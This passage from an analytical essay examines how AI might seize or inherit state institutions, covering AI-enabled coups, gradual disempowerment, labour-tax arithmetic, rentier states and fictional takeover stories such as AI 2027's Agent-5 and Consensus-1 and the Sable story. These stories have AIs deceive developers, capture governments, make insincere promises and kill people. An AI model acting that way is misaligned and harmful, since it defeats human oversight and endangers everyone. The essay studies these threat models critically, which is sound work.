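Rules for AI are patchier. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but exempts the systems a coup would most depend on, those used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects employees who report serious dangers. The law provides some of the transparency Davidson and his co-authors ask for, but it doesn't specify whose orders a model should refuse.

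Anthropic has come closest to their proposal. In the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026, the company tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and not some specialised ones, and the company can change the rule.

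Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, puts more emphasis on human control, ranking it above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of its task. A model must let people shut it down, and must give up on a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft and planned a revision to guide its work from 2027. These provisions are well suited to a misaligned AI, but they help less when the person in control is breaking the law, since a model that simply deferred to its authorised commander would have been useful to Yoon.

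The two aims can conflict. An AI that refuses a president's illegal order is using its own judgement against a human superior, which is what people worried about misaligned AI most want to prevent. Much of the conflict goes away if the AI may refuse orders but not act against the person giving them. It could refuse to clear a helicopter, but it could not lock the president out of his office, and it would still accept correction, retraining or shutdown.

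### What the captors would keep

People who seized a modern state would presumably want to rule it, with its taxes, companies, army and standing abroad, so they would inherit most of its institutions. In that respect the scenario resembles Mexico and Peru more closely than one in which an AI takes power for itself. But they would choose which institutions to keep. The Supreme Court found that Yoon had sent troops and police to take control of bodies such as the Assembly and the media, which could oppose him, but he did not try to close the finance ministry. A more successful group would keep the offices that carry out decisions and close or control the ones that can block them, though it might let parliament go on meeting as long as it voted yes.

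A small group that seized a state with AI could replace most of its office staff, as an AI ruling for itself could, and citizens might get the same tax letters as before. How well the group had to treat citizens would depend partly on whether it still relied on their work.

So the third condition can change without a constitutional amendment. South Korea's institutions resisted capture in 2024 largely because people staffed them. Replacing officials with AI systems that simply obey makes capture easier, though systems that reliably refuse illegal orders could make it harder.

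As long as the AI obeyed the group that seized the state, that group would be its home power, as Spain was for the conquistadors. But a ruler who had replaced his officials with copies of the AI would have to rely on it for information about its own conduct, just like a developer that heard about its AI only from the AI.

If the AI a ruler relied on turned out to be misaligned, he would have made its takeover easier by removing the people who could have resisted it. The AI might then replace him as easily as the East India Company replaced Mir Jafar. A careful ruler could keep some human officers and engineers to watch the AI, but he would have to trust them with enough access to stop it, which they could also use to stop him.

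## Institutions handed to AI step by step

A president who replaced his officials with AI to seize power could end up depending on the AI. An elected government could reach the same point lawfully by automating one office at a time to save money. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The term means the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, government and culture, without any single seizure of power. It could happen without any AI plotting against anyone, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

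### Why institutions serve people

People influence large institutions partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people probably have more influence through being needed. Institutions can't run without people, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

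A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and it needs most citizens to obey the law voluntarily. States that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to recruit police from some part of the population and can't treat that part too badly. Companies need workers and customers, who are largely the same people. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent.

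AI can then substitute for people. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to a rival whose AI is faster and cheaper, and ministries and armies face similar pressure from their budgets or from foreign competitors. Workers and employers who expect a job to disappear stop investing in training for it, which speeds up the replacement. Once an institution no longer needs people, it loses little by neglecting them. Strikes no longer stop production, and robot soldiers have no relatives in a crowd of protesters to make them reluctant to fire. Highland chiefs similarly lost interest in having many tenants once they no longer needed them as fighting men.

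Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. Ideas and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote and recommended most of what people read, and passed ideas on to one another, a harmful ideology could keep spreading no matter how badly its believers fared.

Losses in one area can then cause losses in another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did, and win rules that allow more automation. Remedies can also backfire. For example, if a government taxes AI and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, they become dependent on the government just as it stops needing them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the losses start in culture, because that is where people form the values they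 use to govern everything else. It says recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections, but the work it cites for this dates from 2014.

People could grow richer while their share of wealth and decision-making shrinks. In a more severe outcome, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

### Tax revenue when wages shrink

Taxation is the easiest part of this argument to quantify. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, personal income tax supplied an average of 23.7 percent of members' tax revenue in 2023, and social security contributions another 25.5 percent (OECD, *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024*, 2025). Some income tax falls on pensions, business income and investments, but wages yielded between 60 and 80 percent of income tax revenue in 15 of the 29 countries for which the OECD (2025) has a breakdown. Applying that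 range to the average income tax share and adding social security contributions suggests that labour provides roughly 40 to 45 percent of all tax revenue.

In the European Union the figure is higher. The European Commission (2026) reports that taxes on labour made up 51.5 percent of tax revenue in 2024, taxes on consumption 26.8 percent and taxes on capital 21.6 percent. Suppose half of all labour income moved to the owners of AI. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, put the EU's effective tax rate at 37.0 percent on labour and 19.6 percent on capital, so each euro that moves pays only about 53 percent as much tax as before. For every €100 of revenue today:

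| | Labour | Consumption | Capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 51.5 | 26.8 | 21.6 | 100 |
| Half of labour income moves to capital | 25.8 | 26.8 | 35.2 | 88 |
| The same, with capital taxed at about 26 percent | 25.8 | 26.8 | 47.3 | 100 |

The government loses about 12 percent of its revenue, or nearly 5 percent of GDP. It could recover the money by raising the effective tax rate on capital from 19.6 to about 26 percent, or the economy could grow by 14 percent. Neither sounds impossible, and either would balance the budget. But in the last row wages supply only a quarter of the revenue, down from half, so the government has much less reason to care whether people have jobs.

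This sum is incomplete because it assumes that people who lose their wages go on spending as before and that the new income stays in the country. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), the lasting surplus from AI goes abroad as licence fees to foreign owners. Taxes on companies, robots and computing largely miss it, and only a levy in the customers' country can reach it. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest that governments could rely on consumption taxes once wages fall, but warn that AI may gradually erode human consumption as a tax base too. In *The future of tax policy*, they add that governments might then want to tax the resources that AI systems accumulate.

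My table halves labour income, which is also an extreme assumption. That shift is more than five times as large as the one in Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, where machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services. Output grows by 12 percent in their scenario. If public services keep up with what people want, the deficit still worsens by nearly 1 percent of output, mostly because income has moved to capital, which is taxed less. If the government freezes services, the deficit improves by 1.5 percent.

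The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that opposes taxes on AI use, doubts that anything so drastic will happen. *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (ITIF, 2026) points out that labour's share of US income mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, because displaced workers tended to find other jobs. It calculates that the share would have to drop from 57 to 52 percent in a single year before tax revenue fell. This is less reassuring about workers' influence than about budgets. If labour's share halved over 20 years, it would fall by about 1.4 points a year, well below that 5-point drop. Revenue might then rise every year while the government's reliance on workers shrank by half.

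So far governments have been collecting more tax from labour, which helped push average tax revenue in OECD countries to a record 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024, according to the OECD (2025).

### What oil did to governments

Some governments already live on income that their citizens do little to produce. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. A ruler with oil money can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing the public, and people who pay no tax have less of a claim to be consulted. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as a sign that AI profits could have the same effect.

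*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further and says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say. The claim about political power is better supported. Ross (2015) reviews a literature of hundreds of studies and finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases corruption.

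Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disputed the claim that oil makes countries less democratic. Countries with oil may differ from others in other ways, and a badly run dictatorship may depend on oil because it has developed no other industries. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over a long period to see whether its politics changed as its dependence on oil and minerals did. They found no sign that this dependence undermined democracy.

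Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments in developing countries gained control of them in the 1970s. A later meta-analysis, *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, also finds a negative link between oil and democracy overall, though the link varies by region and with a country's institutions. Norway, Canada and Denmark have remained stable democracies while producing oil, and *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without it.

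On balance, the evidence supports a modest version of the comparison. Oil money seems to help dictators stay in power, but it doesn't reliably turn democracies into dictatorships. Norway is an imperfect test because its government still taxes its people heavily. Personal income tax and social contributions together supplied 45 percent of Norwegian tax revenue in 2023, while corporate taxes supplied 28.8 percent, against an OECD average of 11.9 percent. Oil also replaces only the taxpayer, so oil states still need human police and officials, whom AI might replace as well.

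Andersen and Ross's explanation also creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to tax AI. If foreign companies keep the profits, as in Wossnig's model, a government will be short of money but will still need its taxpayers. If the government captures the profits, it gains the kind of income that helped oil-rich rulers ignore their citizens. The token-tax proposal would charge for each unit of text an AI model processes. To address the dilemma, it calls for legislatures to pass the tax while they still have a reason to spend the proceeds on people. Acting early may get the law passed, but it can't guarantee how a government will spend the money 30 years later.

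### Owners, advisers and voters

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, made the most detailed case against the scenario in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that wages may disappear but argues that the income would still go to people, because by default they own the machines. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50 percent. He expects wealth to become very concentrated, but in the hands of a few people rather than AI systems.

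Davidson also doubts that the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would compete until they had all lost control. If AI were aligned, meaning that it did what its users wanted, these leaders could ask it for honest advice, see the danger and agree to stop. He guesses that a world where every human loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

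One weakness in the argument about owners is that their property is only as safe as the state that protects it. Someone who lives on dividends and loses their property has no wages to rebuild with, as a worker would. Owners' share of wealth may also shrink even if nobody takes their property. Davidson himself describes a possible world in which many people prefer AI that flatters them and pursues some aims of its own, while those who distrust it use it less and so grow richer more slowly. In an invented example, if cautious owners start with 90 percent of all wealth and earn 10 percent a year while careless owners earn 20 percent, after 25 years the cautious owners are almost eleven times richer but their share has fallen to about half.

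Another proposal is to give each person an AI that represents their interests. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such delegates, but Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that companies and governments would have them too. At present, a citizen who sues a large company faces other humans and can sometimes outwit them. A cheap personal model would probably lose to the company's far more expensive one. The company's many copies would also share one goal, while the citizens' delegates would have different ones. A reader suggested that the government could give every citizen an equally capable delegate and let them all debate in a kind of giant parliament. That would deal with the inequality, but it depends on a government that already wants its citizens to have power, which Kulveit also thinks is needed.

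The simplest objection is that voters can act while they still hold power. A slow process gives them time to see what is going wrong, and Davidson thinks it makes sense to leave much of the work until problems become visible. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that the scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, as if societies would slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects political movements, conflict and sudden reversals, possibly before the most powerful AI arrives, because people also react to what they expect to happen.

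Kulveit and colleagues allow for resistance, but argue that a country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't, and that companies will look for ways around the limits. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) presents an imagined history of the years to 2049 in which governments keep turning to visible emergencies and neglect the slower loss of human power. Jedlička is probably right that people will resist. Whether they succeed depends on how much governments and companies still need them, so resistance has a better chance early than late.

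### Decisions that governments already delegate

Governments were handing decisions to software before the current generation of AI. From 2015 to 2019 an Australian scheme known as Robodebt spread welfare recipients' yearly income evenly across the year, compared the result with the income they had reported every two weeks, and demanded repayment of the difference. This simple arithmetic was wrong for anyone with irregular work. In the Netherlands the tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims to investigate, and officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister made a virtual assistant called Diella the minister for public procurement, though it is hard to tell from the title who makes the decisions.

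Robodebt and the Dutch case support both sides. The agencies changed how they treated people without anyone seizing them, the letters still went out under the usual letterhead, and the harm continued for years. But the victims could go to court, talk to journalists and vote. The Australian government conceded that the debts were unlawful and repaid the money, and the Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021. These examples are too few to show how much governments delegate overall, so Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking and security.

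An official may keep her job but stop making the decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that teams of people and AI will compete with unaided people before AI competes alone. If the most productive teams are those whose human members mostly accept the AI's judgement, an office could keep all its staff and still end up pursuing different goals. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that depending on AI does not necessarily disempower people, and those who can check and replace an AI adviser may gain influence by using it.

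It also matters whom a government's AI obeys. If it serves whoever holds office, it gives a president the kind of personal control that makes a coup easier. If it serves the institution, ministers may end up approving decisions they can't easily change. Courts and elections could still settle what the institution is for, if judges and voters understood what they were deciding.

### An inheritance without an heir

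A step-by-step handover leaves human institutions more intact than any other AI scenario. The tax office, the courts and the parliament keep their names, records and legal powers, and no war interrupts their work. In that respect, it looks closer to inheritance than the conquest of Peru was, since the Spaniards killed an emperor and fought for decades before they controlled what they had taken.

But inheriting an institution means using it for one's own ends, and in this case there may be nobody doing that. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. A welfare agency might pursue its cost targets, a company its profits and an army its readiness, each through its own AI, with nobody directing them all. Nobody would collect tribute either.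 AI companies might even pay citizens through the government, though citizens would have no way to make the payments continue.

The handover would also have no event like the fall of the Aztec capital to mark its completion. Kokotajlo's test of when a conquest is complete still works here in principle, because disempowerment becomes permanent when people lose every realistic way to regain their influence. But they might pass that point during an ordinary election year.

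The nearest parallel from the earlier cases is the Mughal emperor Shah Alam. By 1765 Bengal had long since stopped sending him revenue, yet the East India Company still wanted his signature. Voters could end up in a similar position, with everyone still citing their authority but no longer obeying it. Defenders of the scenario sometimes point to the British monarchy, since His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes over which the king has almost no say. But English kings did not lose that power peacefully. Parliament's supporters executed one in 1649, and another fled the country in 1688.

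In both examples the power went to other people, who wanted it and knew what to do with it. That favours Davidson's view that a small group of owners and officials would be more likely than AI to inherit the institutions. If so, the colonial pattern would fit better than it first appears, because the group would have its own purposes and a reason to keep the tax office running, although it would have less reason than the Spaniards did to keep the taxpayers working.

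## An AI with its own robot industry

A small group of owners who took over a state's institutions would still use them to govern other people. A misaligned AI with its own mines, factories and robots might have no such use for them. It would be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, needing no human labour or tribute, and once it had won, no human government could dismiss it. In several writers' detailed scenarios of how this could happen, human institutions mostly last until the robots are ready, and then disappear along with the people.

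### The race ending of AI 2027

The best-known version is AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025. In it, researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, find signs in autumn 2027 that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. In the "race" ending, which the authors found most plausible when they wrote it, Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

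Within months, Agent-5 is advising most senior US government officials. It could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it works through the existing political system. It gives excellent advice, arranges favours between politicians and mostly obeys the rules. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always give it. Tax revenue rises sharply, and politicians who follow its advice spend generously on people who have lost their jobs. According to the short summary of AI 2027, the AI has captured the government well enough that a shutdown is very unlikely.

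The United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the usual regulations don't apply. Displaced workers come for the high pay. Agent-5 directs them through phones and smart glasses. Lee imagined an AI directing people in much the same way, with cameras and earpieces, but these workers are happy to take the job. By the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace agreement under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 serves the AIs that designed it, though the two governments believe it will serve their citizens.

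By this point the human economy hardly matters. A few industries still sell goods to the robots. Leaders and managers keep up what the authors call a "charade" of doing their jobs, and everybody else lives on a luxurious basic income. In early 2030 the robots run out of room, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to build on land where people live. It builds around them for about three months, then decides they are too much of an obstacle and kills them. Afterwards, the only things in the story's final world that look like human institutions are office-like rooms where engineered creatures, which resemble humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves, sit reading displays and approving of everything.

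AI 2027 gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which people could have kept control. The AI can therefore use human government for about two and a half years. The Spaniards wanted labour from the institutions they took over, whereas Agent-5 mainly needs permits, land and investment, which it would otherwise have to fight for.

### Sable, and an AI government with human supporters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Their central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The middle of the book is a story about how that might happen. The blog Astral Codex Ten notes that they offer it only as an example. In the story, a company called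 Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book.

Sable acts in secret at first because it still depends on people to run power stations and factories. It then causes a pandemic, and governments and companies left short of workers turn to AI and robots. Human institutions keep going under great strain and put much of their remaining effort into building their own replacements. When Sable no longer needs them, everyone dies. The Spanish Crown had no machines to replace the people who died in Mexico's epidemics, so it still needed the survivors.

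In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the computer scientist Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman sort the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intends it, and give a story for each type. In the story where AI itself intends the deaths, two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A sizeable minority of people accept them as a government and, with the AIs' help, win a world war against everyone else. The survivors lead pleasant lives while the AIs build enough robots to run an economy without people. Nobody notices, because people no longer have the power to investigate security matters. The AIs then turn the living world, including their own supporters, into raw material.

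Those supporters fare worse than Cortés's allies from Tlaxcala. Spain still needed loyal subjects in Mexico after the Aztecs fell, but the AIs in the story no longer need their allies once the robots can do the work.

None of this is evidence about what an AI would do. Critch and Tsimerman chose to describe only futures in which nearly everyone dies, so their stories can't show how often an AI would spare people. The stories are more useful for checking whether the steps fit together. In all three, the AI has a reason to preserve institutions while it is weak, and each story needs a separate reason for it to destroy them later.

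### What the authors now expect

The AI 2027 team has recently moved its forecasts closer to the dates in the scenario. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Such a researcher is, roughly, an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

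Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that AI 2027 reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecasts, the group's most aggressive, had given this less than a 4 percent chance.

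Others are more cautious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He gave these figures in a conversation with Kokotajlo (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo thinks that unless companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control and misaligned AIs will be in charge in a couple of years, but he does not think everyone will probably be dead by then. He was correcting Patel, who had introduced the conversation by saying that Kokotajlo expected AI to kill everyone within a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident about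 the outcome than about when it will happen.

These forecasts are about mental work. If Lee is right that robots will lag far behind, an AI could govern through human institutions for much longer than it does in AI 2027.

### Whether the people are part of the prize

In his interview with Carl Shulman, Patel said that colonisers usually don't kill the whole population because much of a territory's value is the people who live there, a point he thought he had first heard from Shulman. An AI that wanted to dominate humanity might not have this reason to spare people.

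Shulman replied that it depended, and talked mostly about what fighting would risk. A lion that attacks its neighbour risks death to remove one of many competitors, while other lions benefit without fighting. AIs that could not cooperate might avoid a destructive war for the same reason. But the threat of ruin might not deter an AI the way it deters people. Developers constantly create and delete copies of a model during training, so the model may end up with goals that don't depend on any particular copy surviving. If a few copies survived with enough equipment to rebuild industry, the AI could accept losses that no human government would. Killing people would deprive it of workers only temporarily. Shulman added that the equipment needed to rebuild would have to be either enormous or far more advanced than anything today.

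Shulman's answer does not refute Patel's point about value, which the contrast between Mexico and Tasmania supports. It concerns a second restraint, the danger to the conqueror. Even a conqueror who did not value the natives had to worry that they would kill him, or weaken him so much that a rival could move in. A self-sufficient AI with no rivals would have less reason to fear either.

### The price of leaving people alone

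Even an AI that gained nothing from people might spare them if it had to give up very little to do so. Shulman imagines an AI telling a government whose help it wanted that it was not hostile to humanity and that treating people well afterwards "wouldn't be that costly". An AI would have reason to say this whether or not it meant it, but the second claim looks right.

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman says that humanity uses about $10^{13}$ watts of power and that about $2 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. An AI that captured 5 percent of that sunlight would have $10^{16}$ watts, a thousand times what people use now. It could therefore leave everyone their present energy supply by giving up only 0.1 percent of its own. If it expanded across the solar system, where Shulman estimates that about two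 billion times as much energy is available as reaches Earth, the share it gave up would be too small to notice.

People left to themselves might also build a rival AI. If this gave them a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking everything back, the AI's expected loss would be another 0.1 percent of its resources, as much as it would lose in energy. It could remove most of the risk by closing chip factories and AI laboratories and disbanding armies. So an AI that wanted to spare people while giving up few resources would have reason to dismantle their most powerful institutions, though it might not care whether they kept their village councils and primary schools. Even if it let these remain, it would not be inheriting them, because it would not be using them for anything.

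The small loss from keeping people around matters only if the AI wants them around at least slightly. AI 2027 assumes that Agent-4 cares almost nothing about what people want, just as most people care almost nothing about what insects want. Two of the main disagreements between Kokotajlo and Erdil were how well future AI would treat people and how much comfort to take from the fact that current systems mostly seem nice. If even a little of that niceness survived, the AI might accept a 0.1 percent loss to keep people around.

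But such an AI might not preserve a human society. Patel compared humanity's position to that of an endangered species, which people protect at some expense. Shulman pointed out that conservation doesn't try to give wild animals what they want, since nobody feeds the hungry ones or finds them mates. In AI 2027, Consensus-1 uses even fewer resources by scanning its victims' brains and storing the copies in case it ever wants to study or revive them. That would satisfy a mild interest in humanity without preserving institutions such as courts and tax offices.

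### Gains from trade

Trade might give an AI a selfish reason to leave people where they are. The principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817, shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them does everything better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a day's work produces the following:

| | Circuit boards | or repairs |
|---|---|---|
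| Robot | 20 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

In the time a robot takes to make one repair, it could make two boards, while a person could make only half a board. The AI and the person trade one board for one repair. Each day the person makes two repairs and receives two boards, which would have taken the person two days to make. The AI gives the person two boards, but its robots can make four in the time the repairs would have taken them, so it gains two boards a day.

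This calculation assumes the person is already there, but the person has to eat, and growing food takes land. Suppose the field that feeds one person receives sunlight at an average rate of 10,000 watts. If crops turn 1 percent of it into food, which is generous, the field supplies 100 watts, about what a human body uses. Solar panels on the same field that converted 20 percent would supply 2,000 watts. If each robot uses as much power as a human body, that is enough for 20 robots, which can make 400 boards a day. Even if building and maintaining the robots and panels used up 95 percent of that output, the AI would have 20 boards a day left, so it would gain ten times as much by taking the field as by trading with the person.

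The person can't escape this by working for better pay. Nobody will give more than two boards for a repair, because a robot can do it at that cost. A day's work can therefore earn at most four boards, while renting the field costs up to 20. A landless person would benefit from every exchange and still be unable to afford food. Tenants in Sutherland faced the same problem when sheep farmers could outbid them for their valleys.

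Critch and Tsimerman tell a story of this kind in which nobody means to kill anyone. Robots gain legal rights, join the workforce and eventually outnumber people as voters and consumers. The legislature and the markets still function, but they mostly serve robots. Farmland becomes more valuable for solar panels than for crops, and most people starve. The robots kill some violent protesters, but the famine results from ordinary economic activity.

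Someone who owned the field would be much better off. If the AI had to respect their ownership, they could charge up to 20 boards a day in rent, five times the most anyone could earn by working. People who own enough land, shares or energy could become rich in a machine economy even if nobody wanted their labour. So trade might support people, but only if something stopped the AI from taking what they owned.

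Trade also matters more at the start. In AI 2027, the robot economy could double in about a year by itself, but it grows faster by buying from people, who still own most of the world's factories and mines at that stage. If a robot economy started out the same size as the human economy and doubled ten times while the human economy didn't grow, it would end up about a thousand times larger. Human suppliers would then have little to offer it, although they would still occupy land.

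### Promises

The AI might have promised to treat people well if it was left to build robots undisturbed. Shulman describes an AI that makes governments this offer while threatening them. He says the offer might be sincere, but people would find it hard to tell. A government might accept anyway if the alternative was immediate disaster.

Whether the AI kept its word would depend partly on whose trust it would need later. Once it could do without people, their distrust would do it little harm. The trust of other AIs might matter more, but mistreating people would damage that trust only if those AIs expected to be treated the same way. The East India Company's history suggests that a bad reputation can do the stronger side little harm. Mir Jafar accepted the throne of Bengal from the Company again three years after it had abandoned him.

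AIs might also find better ways to make agreements binding. The 2029 deal in AI 2027 relies on each side watching the other replace its old systems with Consensus-1. AI 2027 says this process "eliminates the need for trust or goodwill on either side". An AI that could bind itself in this way would not need a record of kept promises. People could ask for the same guarantee before giving up power, but they would need experts who could check the new system without relying on the AI's word.

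### Law among AIs

The economist Robin Hanson offered a different reason for hope in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*. He argued that people should care more about whether future robots obey the law than about whether they share human values. Robots would need laws to settle their own disputes over property and contracts peacefully. If they used the same legal system as people, they would be reluctant to rob human owners, because doing so could make their own property less secure.

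Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that because war is expensive and risky, even an AI with strange goals may do better by bargaining and trading. In his view, giving AIs legal rights would make peace more attractive, since they could own property and enforce contracts without first overthrowing a government.

AIs might keep human institutions to settle their own disputes in human courts, with human land registers as evidence. Of the reasons for keeping them, this comes closest to inheritance, because the AIs would be using the institutions for their own ends. They would also know the legal system well, having developed within it and held bank accounts and contracts like everyone else. The Spaniards and the Aztecs shared no legal system before they met.

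But colonial history suggests that powerful parties can keep the peace among themselves without including anyone weaker. In 1494 Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided newly discovered lands outside Europe between them, and the Aztecs and Incas had no say in it. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. In 1900 eight rival powers sent troops to China to fight the Boxers, an anti-foreign movement, although several of them went to war with one another 14 years later. A native ruler who counted on the Europeans' rivalry, or on the laws they used with one another, would have been badly mistaken. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese governments make a similar mistake when they welcome a peace that their AIs have negotiated for themselves.

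Hanson's argument addresses this problem if the AIs are numerous and unequal. A weak AI might oppose seizing human property for fear of setting a precedent that a stronger AI could use against it. If people and AIs held shares in the same companies, that would also discourage seizure, because cancelling the human shares could make everyone's contracts less secure.

But the AIs could also agree on a simple rule that only AIs had secure titles, and a share register would make the rule easy to apply. The Qing kept a shared legal system for centuries while punishing Chinese offenders much more harshly than bannermen. Shulman, discussing a future in which people have solved the alignment problem, observes that many people today could not defend themselves against an army and rely on legal institutions whose staff want to protect their rights. If misaligned AIs ran the courts, human owners would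 have to rely on the AIs' fear of one another, and a merger like Consensus-1 would remove that fear.

### Taking over the institutions first

The conquests are still a fair guide to the early part of these scenarios. Agent-5 gains power by helping each politician pursue their own aims, and the AIs in Critch and Tsimerman's story win with an army of human supporters. Both fit Kokotajlo's description of conquest as a process of convincing people to obey. A government in AI 2027 helps the AI much as the captive Inca emperor Atahualpa helped Pizarro, because people who might otherwise resist still follow the government's orders.

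The comparison fails after the victory. Pizarro's men had to defeat the Inca state before they could collect the tribute they had come for. The AI in AI 2027 captures the government first and uses it to build robots. By the time its victory is complete, it has no work for the tax offices and ministries to organise, and it wants the land where the people they serve live.

If robots improved slowly, the AI might need human workers for decades after it took control. If several AIs remained in competition, they might keep courts and property registers to protect themselves from one another, and people might benefit from some of that protection. An AI might also care about people a little. In that last case, the Spaniards' reasons for keeping Inca institutions would not apply. They kept the labour draft to supply the mines with workers, and could have done without it at Potosí if the silver could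 have been mined without them.
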